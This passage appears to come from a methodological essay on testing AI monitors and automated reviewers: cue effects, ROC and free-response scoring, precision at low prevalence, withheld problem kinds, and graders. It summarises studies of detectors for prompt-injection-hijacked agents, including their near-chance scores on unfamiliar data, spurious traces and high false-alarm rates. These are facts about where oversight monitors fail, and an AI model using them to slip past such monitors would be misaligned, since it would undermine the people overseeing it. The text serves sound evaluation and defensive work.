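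Prompts raise similar difficulties. "Report anything wrong with this file" is shorter than most cued prompts and may lead to a shorter review. A prompt that lists twenty kinds of problem resembles marking every place, since it favours no single kind but still names all twenty. "This file may contain an error" could change how many errors the monitor expects.

Testers can deal with this by writing several neutral prompts before the test and reporting the results for each. The prompts should match the cued ones in length, tone and required output format. One of them should be the prompt that the organisation actually uses, if that prompt names no kind of problem. Suppose three neutral wordings give hit rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, while the cued results stay at 80% and 35%:

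| Hit rate with neutral wording | Benefit | Cost | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35 points | 10 points | 22% |
| 50% | 30 points | 15 points | 33% |
| 55% | 25 points | 20 points | 44% |

The difference between valid and invalid cues is 45 points in every row. Posner and colleagues considered this difference a legitimate measure of whether expectation matters, even when it is uncertain how much comes from valid cues helping and how much from invalid cues hurting. But an organisation choosing between a cued prompt and an open one needs to know both amounts. If it expects 30% of real problems to be of the cued kind, the cue is worth using according to the first row but not according to the other two.

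### Comparing at equal false-alarm rates

In the example, both cues doubled false alarms from 10% to 20%, so part of the benefit may come from a lower criterion. The formulas for d′ and c give a rough estimate of what would happen if testers raised the threshold under the cued prompts until false alarms fell back to 10%.

| Condition | Hit rate as measured | Hit rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
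| Neutral prompt | 50% | 50% |
| Valid cue | 80% | 66% |
| Invalid cue | 35% | 20% |

The benefit shrinks from 30 points to 16, and the loss grows from 15 to 30. The cue now has to cover about 65% of real problems, instead of a third, for the benefit to offset the loss.

This correction assumes that evidence varies as much among clean files as among flawed ones, which was not true of the models Cacioli tested. It is safer to have the monitor score every file and read the hit rates off the measured ROC curves. Testers should equalise the total false-alarm rate, counting false flags of every kind, because people have to check them all. They should set the thresholds on a separate set of clean files.

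A monitor that only answers "flag" or "pass" doesn't produce a curve. Running it repeatedly and counting the flags may not help much. When Mahmud ran three models five times each on every circuit design, the models gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the designs. With an open-weight model, testers can instead use the probability that the model assigns to answering "flag".

Psychologists have also had to separate a cue's effect on sensitivity (d′) from its effect on the criterion. Hawkins et al. (1990) found that cues to a light's position raised d′ in all three experiments and, under some conditions, also shifted the criterion.

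An evaluation also needs to sort false alarms by kind. In *Enhancement of perceptual sensitivity as the result of selectively attending*, Bashinski and Bacharach (1980) had three volunteers look for a faint zero to the left or right of a central point. An arrow gave the correct side on about 80% of the trials with a zero. Hit rates were 83% with a valid arrow, 56% with a neutral plus sign and 53% with an invalid arrow, and the false-alarm rate was 22% in each case. Compared with the plus sign, a valid arrow greatly improved detection, and an invalid arrow did not significantly impair it.

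When Bashinski and Bacharach then sorted the false alarms by the side people reported, the rate was 37% for the uncued side and 17% for the cued side, and a significant cost appeared. But they seem to have divided the uncued-side false alarms by only a fifth of the blank trials and the cued-side ones by the other four fifths, since 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 17% is 21%, close to the overall rate. As a share of all blank trials with an arrow, false alarms would be about 7% for the uncued side and 14% for the cued side, the opposite order. The evidence for a cost therefore depends on the denominator. Testers of AI monitors can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of false findings of each kind per clean file.

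### Counting only correct findings

A monitor should get credit for a problem only if it identifies that problem. Otherwise, false alarms can hide how much an invalid cue lowers the hit rate. Suppose the hit rates in the example count only correct identifications, and the monitor raises false alarms on flawed files as often as on clean ones. With an invalid cue, it identifies the problem in 35% of files and wrongly flags something else in 20% of the remaining 65%, which adds 13 points. If every flag on a flawed file counts, the hit rates become 55% with the neutral prompt, 84% with a valid cue and 48% with an invalid one. The invalid cue then appears to lower the hit rate by 7 points instead of 15, and the break-even share falls from 33% to 19%.

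Radiologists have a method for scoring this kind of search, the free-response ROC, which the physicist Dev Chakraborty did much to develop. The reader marks every suspicious place on an image and rates each mark. A mark close enough to a real lesion counts as a lesion localisation, and any other mark counts as a non-lesion localisation. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, describes the two axes of the curve:

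- The vertical axis shows the share of all lesions that the reader marked correctly, which cannot exceed 1.
- The horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit.

The second axis matters for AI reviewers that write long lists of comments. An ordinary false-alarm rate counts a clean paper with one false comment the same as a clean paper with twelve, although twelve comments take much longer to check.

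A related curve uses only the highest-rated false mark on each case, so its horizontal axis stops at 1. If the false marks come only from clean cases, the area under this curve is the chance that a real lesion gets a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on a clean case. Evaluators can score an AI reviewer the same way if it gives a confidence rating for each finding.

The choice of score can change an evaluation's conclusion. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists read the same mammograms with no limit on how many women they could call back, then with limits of 15% and 10%. The area under the ordinary ROC curve differed significantly between the three conditions, but the share of lesions correctly located and the free-response score did not.

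Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a match. In *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images*, a mark had to be within 3 mm of the lesion's centre and within three quarters of its diameter. For code or text, the rule should cover both the location of the flaw and the explanation of it. A reviewer that points to the right line but describes a nonexistent flaw has not found the problem, while one that explains the real flaw but cites the line where the program crashes, rather than the line that causes the crash, probably has. Researchers should decide how to score such cases, and whether a partial description counts, before they see the results.

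### One problem or several

The main comparison should use files with one problem each. If a file contains both problems A and B, a monitor cued for A may miss B because of the cue or because it has already found A.

Testing files with both problems as well as files with only B separates the effect of the cue from the effect of A's presence. Suppose the monitor catches B in 40% of the B-only files with the neutral prompt and 20% with the cue for A, and that these rates fall to 35% and 10% when A is also present. A's presence then lowers detection of B by 5 percentage points with the neutral prompt and 10 with the cue, perhaps because the cue makes the monitor more likely to find A first. An evaluation that used only files with both problems would estimate that the cue lowers detection of B by 25 points instead of 20.

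Files with a single problem are also simpler to score. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* uses the localisation ROC for images with at most one lesion. Files with several problems need the free-response method, which scores each problem separately.

### When problems are rare

Test sets usually contain far more problems than real work does. Suppose a monitor has an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and one item in a thousand contains a problem. The share of its flags that are correct, known as precision, is

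precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is now the prevalence. Here it is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 1.6%. People would have to check about 62 false flags for every correct one. If half of the test items contained a problem, the same monitor's precision would be 94%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied how tools that look for agents taken over by an attacker's hidden instructions are evaluated. In 11 published evaluations, attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the studies varied that share. One detector they tested had a seemingly good area under the ROC curve (0.879), but only 7.6% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks.

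The choice of clean items mattered as much as rarity. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. A test therefore needs clean items from the work the monitor will read, as well as clean versions of the flawed items.

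Testers can measure H and F on a set with plenty of items both with and without problems, then put the expected prevalence into the formula, so the test set does not need a realistic share of problems. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks until only 2% of the sessions were attacks, which made the interval for one result about two and a half times wider.

A fair evaluation needs many clean items. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a monitor with an 80% hit rate needs a false-alarm rate of 0.08% or less for at least half of its flags to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,750 independent clean items, even if the monitor flags none of them.

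Small errors in the false-alarm rate also make it hard to estimate how common problems are. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. They give a standard correction for the model's errors:

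true prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

If the monitor in the example flags 5.075% of items, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.1%. But if its false-alarm rate is 4.9% instead of 5%, the prevalence is 0.23%, more than twice as high.

### Kinds of problem withheld from the prompt writers

Prompt writers usually improve a monitor's prompt by running it on test problems and revising it to catch what the monitor missed. In doing so, they may unintentionally add cues to the prompt that point to those problems. A score on new examples of the same kinds of problems would not reveal these cues.

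A fairer test withholds whole kinds of problem:

1. Someone who will not write the prompts divides the kinds into a development set and a withheld set.
2. The prompt writers see only the development set.
3. They fix the prompts and thresholds.
4. The testers run the monitor on the withheld kinds and report those results separately.

The withheld kinds can serve this purpose only once, because anyone who changes the prompt after seeing the results has learned something about them. The number of kinds matters more than the number of examples, because even a thousand examples of three withheld kinds give little evidence about a fourth.

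Abbasi and colleagues show how much a detector's results can depend on what testers withhold. Their detectors did about as well on new tasks with familiar tools as on familiar tasks, but the results changed when the researchers hid the names of tools the detectors had seen in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| What the detector uses | All tool names known | No tool names known |
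|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tools, plus general behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Counts of tools, plus general behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The ranking reversed completely, and the crossover came when about half of the tool calls used known tools. The sequence detector's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.5% to 74% at its original threshold. Much of the damage occurred because the detector had never learned how to treat an unknown tool, a problem that does not apply to a prompted language model. Training it with some tool names hidden removed most of the problem. Even so, the best monitor on familiar problems may not be the best on unfamiliar ones, and only a test with withheld kinds of problem can show which is.

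A language model with a general instruction did better on unfamiliar material than trained detectors did. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor for checking whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Using Llama 3.3, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 on AgentDojo, a collection of agent sessions. Detectors trained on another collection scored 0.47 to 0.52, no better than chance. Meta had evaluated the instruction on AgentDojo, so the 0.93 may be optimistic. At AlignmentCheck's standard threshold, however, only about 10% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks.

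Somebody still had to think of the kinds of problems that were withheld. To come closer to testing on problems nobody anticipated, testers can freeze a prompt on a certain date and later test it on problems discovered after that date. The language model's training data must also end before those problems were discovered, because it might otherwise contain the answers.

### Planted and natural errors

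Planted errors let testers give a reviewer the same file with and without a known problem, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared both types in the same 42 circuit designs. The natural errors were made by AI models trying to write the designs, and the planted ones changed a single operation in a correct design. In 504 reviews of each type, 12 reviewer models missed natural errors 28 times and planted errors 9 times. The false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 22% and 21%. The result might differ for errors made by human engineers.

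Planting a problem can also leave traces unrelated to it. In one collection that Abbasi and colleagues used, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacks. A simple detector based on word counts scored 0.999 on this collection and 0.52 on AgentDojo. Testers can check for such traces by training a similar detector on their own files. If it separates flawed files from clean ones for reasons other than the errors themselves, a monitor might be using the same traces.

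*PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains pairs of accounts of the same task, only one of which leads to an unethical act. An AI model wrote all the accounts. The unethical versions contained revealing phrases such as "frame as", so the researchers replaced these with neutral wording and rejected edits that changed more than a quarter of the words. They also showed human raters one account at a time, because seeing the pair together would have made the difference obvious.

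A set of natural errors, like the one METR collected, includes only errors that somebody found, and its labels can be wrong. Mahmud discovered that in six of 120 pairs, the supposedly faulty design was equivalent to the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, those six pairs accounted for half of all apparent misses.

Planted errors are best for measuring the benefits and drawbacks of cueing, where the cued and uncued prompts get the same files. Natural errors are needed to estimate the hit rate in real use. Testers should report results for the two kinds of error separately.

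### Graders and statistics

Graders should know what the planted error is but not which prompt produced each review. A grader who knows that the prompt named an overflow may read a vague comment about "number handling" more generously. A review can also reveal its prompt, for example by opening with "I checked for overflows as requested". Testers can reduce this problem by extracting each finding, rewriting it in a standard form and shuffling the findings from all the prompts together.

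Mahmud's audit of explanations is a useful example. Two AI judges from different companies saw the specification, both versions of the design and the output of the failed simulation, but not the reviewer's name. They labelled each explanation as correct, false or vague. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled false.

Knowing the planted error can make graders too generous, just as knowing where a cancer later appeared changes how radiologists judge an old mammogram. Testers can measure this by having graders also score reviews of the clean twins, which lack the error. If graders say that 3% of the clean-twin reviews identify the error, about 3% of reviews of flawed files may also get undeserved credit.

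Because every file goes through every prompt, testers should compare results file by file. Suppose a monitor reviews 200 flawed files and finds the problem in 100 with the neutral prompt and 70 with an invalid cue. It found 40 problems only with the neutral prompt and 10 only with the invalid cue. McNemar's test leaves out the 150 files where both prompts gave the same result and checks whether a split of 40 to 10 could be due to chance. The invalid cue lowers the detection rate by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Treating the two sets of reviews as unrelated would give a margin of about 10 points.

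Files from the same project or paper are not independent. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 sessions from AgentDojo but calculated their intervals by resampling 117 groups of related tasks. Testers should likewise resample whole papers, projects or kinds of problem. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* treated both readers and cases as samples, so that its results would apply to other readers and cases. Repeated runs of one AI model are not a sample of models, so a test of one model supports conclusions only about that model.

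Testing many prompts also produces some differences by chance. Researchers should name the main comparison in advance and correct the other comparisons for the number of tests. Abbasi and colleagues recorded their predictions for AlignmentCheck before running it, and they acknowledge that most of their other analyses repeated tests whose results they already knew.

### When deployment is cued too

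If a monitor will always have a cue in deployment, a cued test is fair as long as it uses the same cue and the organisation claims only to catch the problems that the cue covers. Pinterest's system, for example, gives the language model a written policy and asks whether a post breaks it. If the model flags unpleasant content that the policy allows, Dobi and colleagues count that as an error, so an open request to find anything wrong would test a different task.

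The objection fails if the testers use their knowledge of what is in each file to choose its cue. A deployed monitor's prompt can list ten kinds of problem, but it can't name only the one that applies, because nobody knows beforehand which one that is. The organisation could run a separate prompt for each kind of problem on every file, but then the test has to do the same and count the false alarms from all ten prompts.

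A real cue will also sometimes be invalid. If a monitor catches 80% of the problems its prompt covers and 35% of the rest, and the prompt covers 60% of real problems, its overall hit rate is 62%. An organisation that reports a hit rate of 80% has to say that it applies only to the kinds of problem listed in the prompt. If the organisation also runs a second reader with an open-ended task, it should test the monitor and the reader together and count the false alarms from both.

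### What to report

An evaluation of an AI monitor or automated reviewer should state:

- the exact wording of every prompt, and what its writers knew about the test problems
- the hit rate with valid, neutral and invalid cues, separately for each kind of problem
- the share of clean items flagged and the number of false findings per clean item under each prompt
- how the testers set the threshold, and the hit rates at equal false-alarm rates
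- what a finding had to contain to count as a hit
- which problems were planted and which were natural, how people found the natural ones, and how many problems each item contained
- where the clean items came from
- which kinds of problem the testers withheld, and when they fixed the prompts
- what the graders knew and how often they disagreed
- the margin of error for the benefit and the cost, and whether the calculation allowed for related items
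- the expected precision at a stated prevalence
- the share of real problems that each cue must cover to break even
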